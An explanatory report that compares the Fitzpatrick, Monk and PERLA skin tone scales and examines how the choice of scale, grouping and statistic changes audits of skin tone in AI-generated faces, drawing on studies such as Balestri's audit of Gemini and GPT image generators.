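Human raters don't apply fixed cutoffs, but they also have few categories for a wide range of darker skin. *Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color* describes the populations grouped under types IV to VI as highly varied. It adds that the scale doesn't capture undertone, the warm or cool cast that can make two people's equally dark skin look different.

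### Where does type IV belong?

Auditors often merge the six types into two or three groups, which makes the measure even coarser. They also disagree on where type IV belongs. Bloomberg counted it as darker skin, while Nizam and Davis put it with type III in a medium group.

It is unclear where Joerg and colleagues divided lighter from darker skin in their audit of skin-disease images. ConsultantLive's account labels the darker group ">IV", which, taken literally, puts type IV in the lighter group. If the symbol should have been "≥", the team used the same dividing line as Bloomberg. Patient Care Online's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color* gives the same percentages but refers only to "light" and "dark" skin.

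Counting type IV as darker skin follows a convention in dermatology. *Assessing Implicit Bias in Dermatology* (2023), for example, defines patients with skin of colour as those with types IV to VI. But type IV's meaning has changed the most of the six, from white to medium brown, so it makes a poor dividing line.

Suppose a generator draws 100 faces: 25 of type I, 30 of type II, 10 of type III, 20 of type IV, 10 of type V and 5 of type VI. The reported share of dark skin depends on the grouping:

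| Grouping | Light or lighter | Medium | Dark or darker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 65% | None | 35% |
| Nizam and Davis | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Joerg and colleagues, if darker means only V and VI | 85% | None | 15% |

A reader who saw only the last column might conclude that one generator drew more than twice as many dark-skinned people as another, although the images are identical.

Merging skin types can also hide a serious change. If an update turned all 15 type V and VI faces into type IV, the darker share would remain 35% under Bloomberg's grouping, even though the generator no longer produced anyone with very dark skin. Under Nizam and Davis's grouping, the dark share would fall from 15% to zero.

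*Gender Shades* also merged the types, as *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* notes, but merging makes sense for comparing error rates because each rate is then based on more people. Merging is less useful in an audit that counts faces, which can easily publish all six counts so that readers can regroup them.

### Why an average type misleads

Fitzpatrick types are ordered categories. On a colour chart, type III is darker than type II and type VI is darker than type V, but the two steps needn't be the same size. Averaging the types treats all the steps as equal.

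This can even reverse a comparison. Suppose generator A produces 52 faces of type III and 48 of type V, while generator B produces 100 faces of type IV. The average type is 3.96 for A and 4 for B, so A seems slightly lighter. Suppose also that every face has the midpoint lightness of its type in the ITA table above: 61.2 for type III, 55.7 for type IV and 46.8 for type V. The average lightness is then 54.3 for A and 55.7 for B, so A's faces are slightly darker on average.

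An average error measured in skin types also gives the direction of the error, but not a fixed difference in colour. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, an AI classifier labelled pictures of patients and rated their skin 0.39 types darker on average than a dermatologist did. If the types followed the usual ITA cutoffs at b* = 16, 0.39 of a type would be about 2 units of lightness within type III and nearly 5 within type V.

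Auditors can avoid the problem by reporting the median type, or the share of faces at or above each type, because both depend only on the order. Ignoring the order also loses information. Nizam and Davis give the scale's ordered structure as one reason for using it, but their alignment error treats the types as unordered categories. If a generator that draws equal numbers of all six types shifts a tenth of all its faces from type I to another type, the error is 0.02 whether those faces become type II or type VI.

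### The case for keeping the scale

Many researchers know about these problems and use the scale anyway, for practical reasons. It's familiar and built into clinical guidelines and teaching, according to *Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color*. Nizam and Davis add that it has become a common standard in research on AI fairness and that software can assign a skin type from the ITA.

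Another advantage of the scale is continuity with earlier work. *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* used it partly to match previous studies of skin tone in that field, since tracking a trend requires a consistent measure. But using the same scale isn't enough if the labelling method changes. That study's classifier matched the dermatologist's label for only 45.7% of the images used to check it, although it came within one type for 90.7%.

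The study argues that this imprecision matters little because it merged the types into three groups of two. Merging removes confusion between types I and II, but not between types II and III, which fall in different groups. Agreement on the three groups was low, with a kappa of 0.22, partly because 81% of the images in the check showed light skin. A better defence is that the classifier tends to rate skin too dark, so it will usually overstate the number of dark-skinned people and is unlikely to create a false shortage of them.

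Six types are also enough to detect a very large skew. Balestri classed nearly 90% of the people that GPT Image 1.5 drew from neutral prompts as type I or II. Even if a third of those faces belonged in type III or darker, about 60% of all faces would still be in the two lightest types. Moving type IV from one group to another wouldn't change that figure. Either change could erase a gap of five percentage points between two generators, especially if many of their faces are close to the line between types III and IV.

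## How do the Monk and PERLA scales differ from Fitzpatrick, and are they better?

The Monk and PERLA scales define each step by a visible colour instead of by how skin burns and tans, and both have nearly twice as many steps as Fitzpatrick's. That makes them better suited to counting skin tones in pictures. The evidence for Monk's scale is fairly good. People's ratings of themselves agree better with a trained rater's than they do on Fitzpatrick's scale, and its steps follow measured skin colour somewhat more closely. But neighbouring steps overlap a lot in practice, so the ten steps don't give auditors ten reliable categories. Hardly anyone has compared PERLA with Fitzpatrick directly.

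### Ten colours for AI testing

Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies social perception and inequality, created the Monk Skin Tone (MST) scale. Google adopted it to test AI, and Monk worked on it there as a visiting researcher. The scale runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Each step has a flat swatch and a shaded sphere, which shows how the colour looks in light and shadow.

The Monk scale's ten steps were a compromise between the Fitzpatrick scale and much longer charts. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, which Monk co-wrote, argues that Fitzpatrick's scale is skewed towards lighter skin, while annotators using a chart as long as von Luschan's, with 36 tiles, have to choose between shades they can barely tell apart. The argument is plausible, but it is based on experience with other scales rather than a test comparing eight, ten and twelve steps.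 Weir and colleagues also point out that no public document explains how Monk chose the ten shades or the spacing between them.

The Monk scale's steps are unevenly spaced. Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, calculated the colour difference (Delta E) between neighbouring swatches on several scales. Neighbouring Monk swatches differ by 11.3 on average, but steps 1 and 2 differ by only 3.0 and steps 9 and 10 by 6.8. The team treated differences below 2 as indistinguishable, a threshold that every Monk step meets but ten of von Luschan's tiles do not. Still, 3.0 is half the average difference that Amano and colleagues measured between people's inner and outer forearms. An annotator looking at a portrait in warm light is unlikely to distinguish step 1 from step 2 reliably.

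### Eleven colours for interviewers

PERLA, the Project on Ethnicity and Race in Latin America, is a group of social scientists who study inequality in the region. Surveys there had usually asked people to state their own race or ethnicity. PERLA also wanted to record how people look to others, because this often affects how others treat them. PERLA's *The Color Palette* explains that the team took eleven colours from internet photographs and tested them extensively with interviewers, to see whether the palette was easy to use and covered the skin tones they met. Interviewers compared the colours with respondents' faces without showing them the palette.

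The designers also tried to include pinker and yellower skin, so the swatches don't get steadily darker. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Contemporary and Historical Skin Color Rating Scales*, measured the lightness (L*) of each swatch. Swatch 3 is slightly lighter than swatch 2, and swatches 10 and 11 are equally light. Swatches 5 and 6 are 15 units apart, so a face midway between them is seven or eight units from the nearest swatch. Small changes in a generator's output could go unnoticed in that gap, or could move many faces from one swatch to the other at once.

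| | Fitzpatrick | Monk | PERLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Original use | Setting ultraviolet doses | Measuring visible skin tone | Surveys in Latin America |
| What defines a step | Burning and tanning | A colour | A colour |
| Lightness (L*), lightest to darkest swatch | 86 to 16, on one unofficial chart | 94 to 15 | 88 to 16 |

The Fitzpatrick, Monk and PERLA scales extend almost equally far into dark skin, but Monk extends furthest into light skin. The ranges for Fitzpatrick and Monk come from Lipnick and colleagues, and the range for PERLA comes from Khan and colleagues.

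### Why the General Social Survey switched to PERLA

The General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, began recording skin tone in 2012 with the Massey-Martin scale, the ten-colour chart that O'Malley and colleagues used in their audit of psoriasis images. Wells (2026) reports in *Implementing the PERLA Skin Tone Scale in the GSS* that interviewers had been putting between a third and half of all respondents in the lightest category, which made the scale nearly useless for studying differences among light-skinned people. The survey replaced it with PERLA, which the advisory board recommended in late 2023 because it separates lighter tones better.

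The survey team then found two versions of PERLA. The official one was on a website at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the other was on a Princeton University site that has since closed. Ten of the eleven colours were the same, but the Princeton version had a much paler swatch at the light end and lacked one of the official tan swatches. Edward Telles, the sociologist who led PERLA's development, confirmed the official version but couldn't explain where the other came from.

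The team judged the extra pale swatch useful and added it to the official eleven to make a twelve-step scale called PERLA+1. Interviewers first used it in 2024. Researchers can merge its first two steps to compare results with ordinary PERLA data, as long as people in the palest step would otherwise have been placed in the second.

Two studies that both report using PERLA may therefore have used different colours. Khan and colleagues took their copy from the Princeton site, but the lightest swatch they measured had an L* of 88, while the colour code of the extra pale swatch gives about 98. They therefore probably measured the official colours. Auditors can prevent this uncertainty by publishing the colour codes they used.

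The GSS switched scales to distinguish more finely among people with light skin, whereas critics of Fitzpatrick's scale usually want finer distinctions among people with dark skin. Extra light shades could help an auditor compare two generators that both draw mostly light-skinned people, but they wouldn't show whether either generator draws enough people with dark skin.

Wells reports no ratings from the new scale, so it isn't yet clear whether PERLA+1 solved the crowding at the light end. Some respondents to the 2024 survey also rated themselves online, which makes it possible to check how ratings depend on the rater. If the survey's data prove reliable, they could give auditors a recent reference distribution of visible skin tone in the US population, which Fitzpatrick's scale lacks. The AmericasBarometer, a survey of countries across the Americas, has used PERLA since 2012 and could serve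 the same purpose elsewhere.

### From interviewers to software

An interviewer compares a palette with someone's face in person. A program can instead match a face in an image to the nearest swatch, as Balestri's audit did with PERLA. This makes any palette easy to automate, but the program doesn't adjust for lighting as an interviewer would.

CASCo ("classification algorithm for skin color"), which Rejón Piña and Ma published in 2023, is one of the ready-made tools social scientists now have for measuring skin colour in pictures. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on everyday photographs of faces that human annotators had labelled on the Monk scale. CASCo's result matched the annotators' label for 12% of the photographs and was within one step of it for 28%. Random guessing would have scored 10% and 28%.

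This test used Monk's categories, so it doesn't directly measure how well software assigns PERLA steps, but lighting would cause similar errors with any palette. One of the tool's other published scores is also impossible. On the Casual Conversations v2 collection, it supposedly found the exact step for 14% of faces but came within one step for only 7%, although every exact match is also within one step.

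### Monk against Fitzpatrick on real people

Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2024), in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, surveyed 2,214 people in the United States about three scales: Fitzpatrick's, Monk's, and the 40 shades of the cosmetics brand Fenty Beauty. Respondents, especially those from historically marginalised communities, found Fitzpatrick's scale less inclusive than the other two. Monk's scale has only a quarter as many shades as Fenty's but was still seen as more inclusive than Fitzpatrick's, which supports using a short scale. The survey doesn't show that Monk ratings are accurate, because people can feel that a palette represents them well even if raters use it inconsistently.

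*Raising the standard for skin tone labels* (Diamantidis, Ingvar and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, tested accuracy more directly in 517 adults recruited at dermatology clinics in Rotterdam. One of three trained investigators rated each person on the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales, participants rated themselves without seeing those ratings, and a spectrophotometer measured the colour of their forearms. Monk ratings correlated more strongly with measured colour than Fitzpatrick ratings did, particularly when people rated themselves.

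Participants also agreed better with the investigators on the Monk scale, with a weighted kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.76 for Fitzpatrick. Diamantidis and colleagues used quadratic weights, which penalise a disagreement by the square of its size. Kappa weighted this way tends to be higher on scales with more steps, so part of the difference may come from the statistic. The poster's count of large disagreements is stronger evidence for Monk. Gaps of three steps or more were more common on the Fitzpatrick scale, even though three steps is half of that scale and less than a third of Monk's.

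In Rotterdam, people with the same Monk rating were only slightly more alike in skin colour than people with the same Fitzpatrick type. The standard deviation of the individual typology angle (ITA) was 11.8 degrees within a typical Monk step, 86% of the 13.7 degrees within a typical Fitzpatrick type. If both scales divided the same range of skin colour evenly, each of Monk's ten steps would be 60% as wide as each of Fitzpatrick's six types.

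### Which people count as dark

Lipnick and colleagues compared the scales on 789 adults in San Francisco, some healthy volunteers and some intensive care patients. Because Fitzpatrick's scale has no official colours, they used a six-colour chart from the internet. This makes the study especially relevant to audits that use the scale the same way. They counted Fitzpatrick types V and VI and Monk steps 8 to 10 as dark. Diamantidis and colleagues published shares for the same groups.

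| Definition of dark skin | San Francisco | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick types V and VI | 26% | 28% |
| Monk steps 8 to 10 | 16% | 13% |
| ITA below −30 degrees | 14% | Not reported |

In both cities, Fitzpatrick's scale put many more people in the dark group than Monk's did. Lipnick and colleagues also found that 41% of the people classed as dark on Fitzpatrick's chart were classed as medium on Monk's scale. A medical study that relied on the Fitzpatrick chart could therefore look more diverse than it was. An image generator's output could also look more diverse than it was if raters judged generated faces as they judged these patients.

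Some of the difference depends on where researchers set the cutoff for dark skin. When the San Francisco team counted only type VI as dark, the Fitzpatrick share fell to 16%, the same as the Monk share. Colour alone doesn't determine which cutoff is right, but auditors should check that the "dark skin" groups on the two scales cover similar colours before comparing them.

Monk's scale was slightly more consistent across repeated ratings. When the San Francisco team rated the same people on several days, the ratings typically varied by one step on both scales, but one step is a smaller change on Monk's ten-point scale than on Fitzpatrick's six-point scale.

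### How closely the steps follow measured colour

Weir and colleagues compared Fitzpatrick's and Monk's scales with colorimeter readings from 47 of their 64 patients in New York. They measured how well each scale sorted the readings into separate groups, using the Davies-Bouldin index:

DB = (1/k) Σ maxⱼ (sᵢ + sⱼ) / dᵢⱼ

Here k is the number of categories, sᵢ is how widely the readings in category i are spread around their centre, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of categories i and j. For each category, the formula finds the other category it overlaps with most, then averages these overlaps across all categories. A lower score means the categories are tighter and further apart.

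Monk's scale scored 2.70, the Pantone SkinTone Guide (a set of 138 swatches) scored 7.59, and Fitzpatrick's scale scored 10.59. Lower is better, but Monk's score is still far from good, because it means that the combined spread of a Monk step and its most overlapping neighbour was on average 2.7 times the distance between their centres. A second measure, the silhouette index, was close to zero for all three, which means that a typical reading was about as close to another category as to its own.

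The comparison also put Fitzpatrick's scale at a disadvantage. The dermatologists gave each patient one type, based on questions about sunburn, and the team applied it to all eleven places where they measured the skin, from the forehead to the sole of the foot. Raters chose a Monk step separately for each place. Skin colour varies over the body, so a single type per person was bound to cover a wide range of colours. The result therefore doesn't show how a Fitzpatrick colour chart would have compared with Monk's swatches.

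Two raters who judged the patients in person agreed well on the Monk scale, with a linear-weighted kappa of 0.75. When they used the Pantone guide, kappa was only 0.45 for depth of colour and 0.37 for undertone. More swatches can apparently make ratings less consistent, which supports Monk's decision to stop at ten. The study can't show whether Monk's scale is more reliable than Fitzpatrick's, because nobody rated the patients' Fitzpatrick types by eye in person.

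Weir and colleagues found another advantage of Monk's scale when they tested a program that estimates melanoma risk from pictures of skin lesions. All the lesions were presumed harmless, so a fair program should have given similar scores across skin tones. The scores differed more between distant Monk steps than between distant Fitzpatrick types, and lesions on skin at steps 8 and 9 stood out. But only 38 of the 587 lesions were in those two steps, and large differences are more likely to arise by chance in small groups.

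The instruments in these studies are also imperfect references. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured 52 people's foreheads with two commercial devices. Each device gave consistent readings, but one gave ITAs about 36 degrees lower than the other on average. It is therefore reasonable to compare two scales against the same device, as the New York and Rotterdam teams did, but the boundaries from one device can't be treated as exact for another.

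### The indirect case for PERLA

Researchers have mainly compared PERLA with the Massey-Martin scale. In *Measuring Skin Color*, Gordon, Branigan and colleagues (2022) had 46 college students and two staff members rate the students' skin on both scales. The students and 459 people online also rated 40 stock photographs of faces, with each person using one of the two scales.

Different raters gave similar PERLA scores to the same photograph. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was 0.87 among the students and 0.85 online. The Massey-Martin scores were almost as consistent, at 0.86 and 0.83. The average scores on the two scales had a correlation of at least 0.97, so for most purposes the scales were interchangeable. PERLA's advantage was at the light end, where photographs that all scored 1 on the Massey-Martin scale ranged from 1 to 3 on PERLA.

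PERLA ratings also closely followed the lightness readings of two handheld devices, but they recorded undertone less well. The measured redness and yellowness of the skin peaked in the middle of the scale and fell towards both ends, so a person's PERLA number doesn't show whether their skin is pinker or yellower than that of someone equally dark. A single row of colours can't separate lightness from undertone, so Monk's ten-colour scale has the same limitation as PERLA's eleven-colour one.

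These results make it likely that PERLA measures visible skin tone better than a questionnaire about sunburn, but they don't show that it is better than a Fitzpatrick colour chart. Neither Gordon and colleagues nor Wells compared the two, and the large studies in San Francisco, Rotterdam and New York did not include PERLA. Balestri applied both scales to generated faces and found that they give different counts, but couldn't show which count is more accurate because the audit included no people of known skin colour.

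In field surveys, PERLA ratings may also depend on who does the rating. Gordon and colleagues cite an analysis of the AmericasBarometer survey that attributed about a fifth of the variation in PERLA ratings to the interviewers. Only one interviewer rated each respondent, so the analysis couldn't separate the interviewers' habits from real differences between the people they rated. An auditor who uses such a survey as a reference distribution should still expect some of its variation to come from the raters.

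### Training people to use Monk's scale

Google and Monk published a set of examples, MST-E, to teach annotators the scale. It contains 1,515 images and 31 videos of 19 people, taken in varied poses and lighting within a few hours so that their skin had no time to tan or fade. Monk approved each person's step on the scale. The people come from several ethnic groups, which should help annotators separate skin tone from race.

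*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* reports how closely other people's skin tone ratings matched Monk's. In a pilot, some dermatologists tried to judge the skin under people's clothes, as they might for a patient, so the researchers recruited portrait photographers instead. For 18 well-lit or poorly lit portraits, the median rating from five photographers in India was within one step of Monk's on 16, and the median from five in the United States was within one step on 15.

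The researchers then hired professional annotators without specialist knowledge in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines, five per country for each image. The median of the 25 ratings was within one step of Monk's answer for 18 of the 19 people. On average it was 0.78 of a step away, in both good and bad light. Annotators can evidently allow for lighting much better than the pixel-matching programs do. But because a gap that large remained even with 25 annotators, an audit shouldn't make much of small differences between neighbouring steps.

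Agreement with Monk shows that people can learn to use the scale as he intended, which is what an auditor needs when studying how viewers perceive a face. It isn't quite the same as accuracy, since the standard was his judgement and not an instrument reading.

Annotators in different countries used the scale differently. For one portrait, the Indian photographers mostly chose steps 3 to 5 and the Americans steps 5 to 7. An audit that counted steps 1 to 5 as light could therefore classify the same face differently depending on where its annotators lived. For difficult pictures, the paper recommends two annotators in each of five regions, or annotators from the region where people will use the AI system. The first option averages out regional differences, and the second is better for learning how a particular audience sees the images.

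A better palette doesn't stop race from influencing ratings either. Weir and colleagues cite an experiment by Cook and colleagues in which the race of the rater and of the person in the picture affected both Monk and Fitzpatrick ratings, even when skin lightness was the same. Khan and colleagues found that Black raters saw more variation among photographs of Black people than other raters did, on PERLA and two other scales.

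Raters also need to see the right colours. Lipnick and colleagues printed their Fitzpatrick chart themselves on bright white paper but had a professional photo service print Monk's scale, and different inks or papers could have changed the colours on either one. Online annotators see the swatches on screens with different settings. Showing the swatches beside the face on the same screen should reduce this problem, because the screen then alters both, though not always equally.

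### Everyday photographs and automatic Monk labels

Matias and colleagues built a larger dataset for training software because the licence for MST-E forbids that use. They selected 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people from existing face collections, partly to include more people with very light or very dark skin. One annotator assigned a Monk step to every person, and two others checked 1,000 people, 100 from each step.

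The annotators chose exactly the same step 38.8% of the time and came within one step 88% of the time. The ICC was high (0.94) despite the few exact matches because the checked sample was spread evenly from the palest to the darkest people, so annotators could disagree by a step and still put nearly everyone in the right order. The ICC would be lower on the output of a generator that draws mostly people in steps 2 to 4.

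The team used the dataset to train a classifier called SkinToneNet. For people who weren't in its training data, it predicted the exact step for 43% of photographs and came within one step for 87%, about as often as the human annotators agreed with one another. It was less accurate on two outside collections, with 26% and 27% exact matches and about 70% within one step.

The team also measured how much accuracy is inflated by a common flaw in such tests, which is putting different photographs of the same people in both the training and test sets. The classifier's average accuracy across the ten steps was 90.5% with this overlap and 44.9% when the researchers kept the people separate. It had apparently learned to recognise individuals instead of judging their skin. If a skin tone classifier is advertised as near-perfect, auditors should check how its makers divided the pictures.

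### An audit that used all ten steps

Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, used Monk's scale to test whether image generators give richer people lighter skin. To choose a rater, they first had three vision-language models and 60 people rate MST-E pictures. The people took part through an online survey at a university in Munich, and each rated 108 pictures.

| Rater | Average error, in steps | Exact step | Right group of three | Kappa for the groups |
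|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 35% | 81% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 27% | 79% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 19% | 71% | 0.57 |
| Best person | 1.20 | 37% | 72% | 0.60 |
| All 60 people | 1.46 | 26% | 59% | 0.34 |

Maurya and colleagues reasonably chose GPT-5 mini, but their comparison understates how well people can do the task. The volunteers had none of the training that Google's annotators received, and they were scored individually rather than by the median of a panel. Even so, the best of them found the exact step slightly more often than GPT-5 mini. MST-E had also been public since 2023, so the models could have been trained on some of its pictures.

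For the audit, Maurya and colleagues wrote prompts for ID photographs of people in 210 occupations, describing each person as coming from either a high-income or a low-income family. Half the prompts also specified a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up. Three generators produced 2,515 usable portraits. The table shows the share of faces that GPT-5 mini placed in steps 1 to 5, along with the average step.

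| Generator | Steps 1 to 5, high income | Steps 1 to 5, low income | Average step, high income | Average step, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100% | 84% | 2.88 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5 Image mini | 98% | 60% | 3.52 | 5.13 |
| Grok 2 Image | 91% | 65% | 4.26 | 5.06 |

All three generators drew people with darker skin when the prompt mentioned a low income. The occupations were the same in both groups, so jobs can't explain the difference. The gap narrowed only slightly with the stricter prompts, which makes it less likely that make-up or background caused it. Lighting could still explain part of the gap if the generators lit poorer people less brightly. Also, nobody had tested GPT-5 mini's accuracy on generated faces.

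Monk's finer steps changed the comparison between Grok and Gemini. Grok seems more biased by the share of faces in steps 1 to 5, the light group, which fell by 26 percentage points for Grok and only 16 for Gemini. But Gemini's average step shifted almost twice as much as Grok's. Most of Gemini's faces became darker without leaving the light group, so the two-group count missed much of the change. Averages are risky because Monk's steps aren't equally far apart, but the medians support the same conclusion. With the less restrictive prompts, Gemini's median moved from step 3 to step 5 and Grok's from 4 to 5.

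An auditor who merges Monk's steps gives up this advantage, and researchers don't agree on how to merge them. For testing pulse oximeters, the US Food and Drug Administration groups the steps as 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10, according to Diamantidis and colleagues. Lipnick and colleagues put step 4 in the medium group instead. Maurya and colleagues used 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 10 to choose their rater, then split the generated faces into two groups at the boundary between steps 5 and 6, which they hadn't tested. So a face at step 4 can count as light or medium, and one at step 7 as medium or dark, much as type IV changes groups on Fitzpatrick's scale.

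## Does the choice of scale change an audit's result?

Few auditors have scored the same generated faces on more than one scale. Those who have reached the same broad conclusion on each scale, but the choice of scale can change how large the gap between two generators looks, which generator seems more varied, and which prompt seems to give the lightest faces. The most detailed evidence comes from Balestri's 2026 audit, which used the Fitzpatrick, Monk and PERLA scales.

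### Two generators on three scales

Balestri tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (Gemini) and GPT Image 1.5 (GPT) as they stood in late January 2026. He ran four prompts 400 times each on both generators: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri reduced each of the 3,200 faces to one colour and matched it to the nearest swatch on each scale. DeepFace, a free facial-analysis program, estimated each person's sex and race.

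The table combines Balestri's results. The grouped Fitzpatrick shares and the PERLA means in official numbering were calculated from the paper's tables, and Balestri does not state them.

| Generator and prompt | Women | Mean Monk step | Mean PERLA, as published | Mean PERLA, official numbering | Types I and II | Type III | Types IV to VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, "a human being" | 0.8% | 3.50 | 9.05 | 2.95 | 89.3% | 10.8% | 0.0% |
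| GPT, "a person" | 36.2% | 3.52 | 8.90 | 3.10 | 94.3% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT, "an individual" | 8.0% | 3.85 | 8.75 | 3.25 | 90.1% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT, "someone" | 72.5% | 3.42 | 8.91 | 3.09 | 93.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini, "a human being" | 86.5% | 4.16 | 8.68 | 3.32 | 69.4% | 22.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemini, "a person" | 99.0% | 5.14 | 7.82 | 4.18 | 28.4% | 53.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini, "an individual" | 89.8% | 4.46 | 8.05 | 3.95 | 51.3% | 24.2% | 24.5% |
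| Gemini, "someone" | 99.5% | 4.49 | 8.51 | 3.49 | 69.2% | 19.8% | 11.0% |

The two PERLA columns run in opposite directions because PERLA numbers its palette from 1 for the lightest skin to 11 for the darkest, while Balestri numbers it from dark to light. Anyone who looked up GPT's published mean of about 9 on the official palette would wrongly conclude that GPT mostly draws people with very dark skin. Subtracting each published mean from 12 converts it to the official numbering.

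Both generators produce mostly light-skinned faces, but GPT's are lighter than Gemini's on all three scales and for all four prompts. Overall, about 92% of GPT's faces are type I or II (the paper's text rounds this to "nearly 90%"), compared with 55% of Gemini's. Only four of GPT's 1,600 faces are type IV, and none is darker.

The size of the gap between Gemini and GPT faces depends on the scale. For both Fitzpatrick and PERLA, Balestri reports a Mann-Whitney test, which compares every Gemini face with every GPT face. With 1,600 faces from each generator, there are 2.56 million pairs. The test statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which one generator's face has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives a percentage that can be compared across scales.

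On the Fitzpatrick scale, U is 1.90 million, so Gemini's face is the darker one in 74% of pairs. On PERLA, U is 942,000, so Gemini's face is the lighter one in 37% of pairs and the darker one in 63%. No difference would give 50%, so the gap looks about twice as large on the Fitzpatrick scale, even though the faces and their measured colours are the same.

### Which prompt gives the lightest faces?

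Which prompt gives GPT's lightest faces depends on the scale. It is "someone" by mean Monk step, "a human being" by mean PERLA score, and "a person" by the share of faces in Fitzpatrick types I and II. By that Fitzpatrick share, "a human being" gives the darkest faces of the four prompts.

These differences are small. "A human being" and "a person" are 0.15 of a step apart on PERLA, and their shares of faces in types I and II differ by 5 percentage points, or 20 faces out of 400. Each gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce between two prompts, but four prompts and three scales allow many comparisons, and a few will stand out by chance. These figures therefore don't show that one of GPT's prompts is fairer than another.

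PERLA's official swatches don't get steadily darker as their numbers rise, which may explain part of the contradiction. GPT's faces average close to swatch 3, which is slightly lighter than swatch 2. If Balestri used the official colours, a face that moved from swatch 3 to swatch 2 would count as lighter even though swatch 2 is darker. The two swatches may differ more in undertone than in lightness, so a prompt's faces could score as lighter on PERLA because they are pinker or yellower.

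Balestri treats Fitzpatrick types as ordered categories and reports the share of faces in each, but averages the Monk and PERLA scores as if their steps were roughly equal. Khan and colleagues warn against averaging PERLA scores this way and suggest that the swatches' measured lightness is better suited to averaging than their numbers. Some of the apparent disagreement between scales may therefore come from comparing an average with a share.

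In Gemini's results, whether "a person" or "an individual" seems to give darker faces depends on the statistic, even on a single scale. The median face is type III for "a person" and, narrowly, type II for "an individual". The Monk and PERLA means are also darker for "a person". But "an individual" has more faces in types IV to VI (24.5% against 17.9%), and about 25 of its 400 faces are type V or VI, compared with two for "a person".

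More than half of the faces for "a person" are type III, with few very light or very dark ones, while the faces for "an individual" are more spread out. An auditor interested in the typical face would call "a person" the darker prompt, but one interested in whether people with dark skin appear at all would say "an individual" is darker. Changing the palette wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because both auditors are using the same shares of faces in the six Fitzpatrick types.

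### Which generator is more varied?

The scales disagree more seriously about variety. Balestri writes that Gemini's scores vary considerably more than GPT's for every prompt, on Monk as well as on PERLA. The paper's own standard deviations support this for PERLA but not for Monk:

| Prompt | Monk, GPT | Monk, Gemini | PERLA, GPT | PERLA, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
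| "a person" | 1.48 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| "an individual" | 1.38 | 1.68 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| "someone" | 1.45 | 1.34 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

On Monk's scale, GPT's faces vary more than Gemini's for three of the four prompts. For "a person", GPT's standard deviation is more than twice Gemini's. An auditor who used only Monk's scale could report that GPT draws a wider range of people for that prompt, even though 94% of them are Fitzpatrick type I or II.

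The likely cause is the position of Monk's swatches. In *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, Ulrich, Zink and colleagues (2025) calculated the individual typology angle (ITA) of each swatch and set the boundary between neighbouring steps halfway between their angles. The table compares the resulting ranges with the usual Fitzpatrick cutoffs.

| Monk step | ITA range | Matching Fitzpatrick types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Above 57.5° | I |
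| 5 | 30.6° to 57.5° | A little of I, all of II, most of III |
| 6 | −4.6° to 30.6° | The rest of III, all of IV, part of V |
| 7 | −37.8° to −4.6° | The rest of V, a little of VI |
| 8 to 10 | Below −37.8° | VI |

By this measure, only three of the Monk scale's ten steps cover types II to V, so the scale divides very light and very dark skin more finely than the skin in between. Gemini's faces for "a person" are mostly types II, III and IV, which correspond to steps 5 and 6 in the table, so their Monk scores hardly vary. GPT's paler faces can fall anywhere in steps 1 to 5, so small differences in colour produce large differences in score.

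Some differences between swatches are too small to mean much. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) took colorimeter readings from both sides of people's faces in a study of more than 1,700 volunteers. The average colour difference (Delta E) between the two sides was 3.5, more than the 3.0 between the first two swatches on the Monk scale.

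The ITA ranges don't reproduce Balestri's labels exactly, because Balestri matched whole colours, including redness. GPT's faces for the prompt "a human being" had a mean Monk step of 3.50, which is possible only if at least 37.5% of them were in steps 1 to 4. By ITA, all of those faces would be type I, but with the Fitzpatrick swatches, Balestri classed only 27.0% of the prompt's faces as type I. So at least a tenth of the faces must have matched one of Monk's four palest swatches but been classed as type II or III.

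### Three labels from one measurement

Balestri used several scales partly to avoid relying on any single one. This guards against an odd palette, but it can't reveal an error in the measured colour, because all three labels come from the same measurement. If the colour correction made all of GPT's faces too light, they would be too light on every scale.

Checking this would need a second measurement, such as ratings by people who hadn't seen the software's results. The race estimates are a weak substitute, but they suggest a problem. DeepFace classed 38 of GPT's faces as Black, but only four of GPT's faces were measured as type IV or darker, so at least 34 of the 38 must have been measured as types I to III. Some Black people have light skin, and DeepFace may have been wrong about others, but the proportion is high enough to suspect that the pipeline lightened dark faces. Balestri's contrast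 adjustment is one possible cause.

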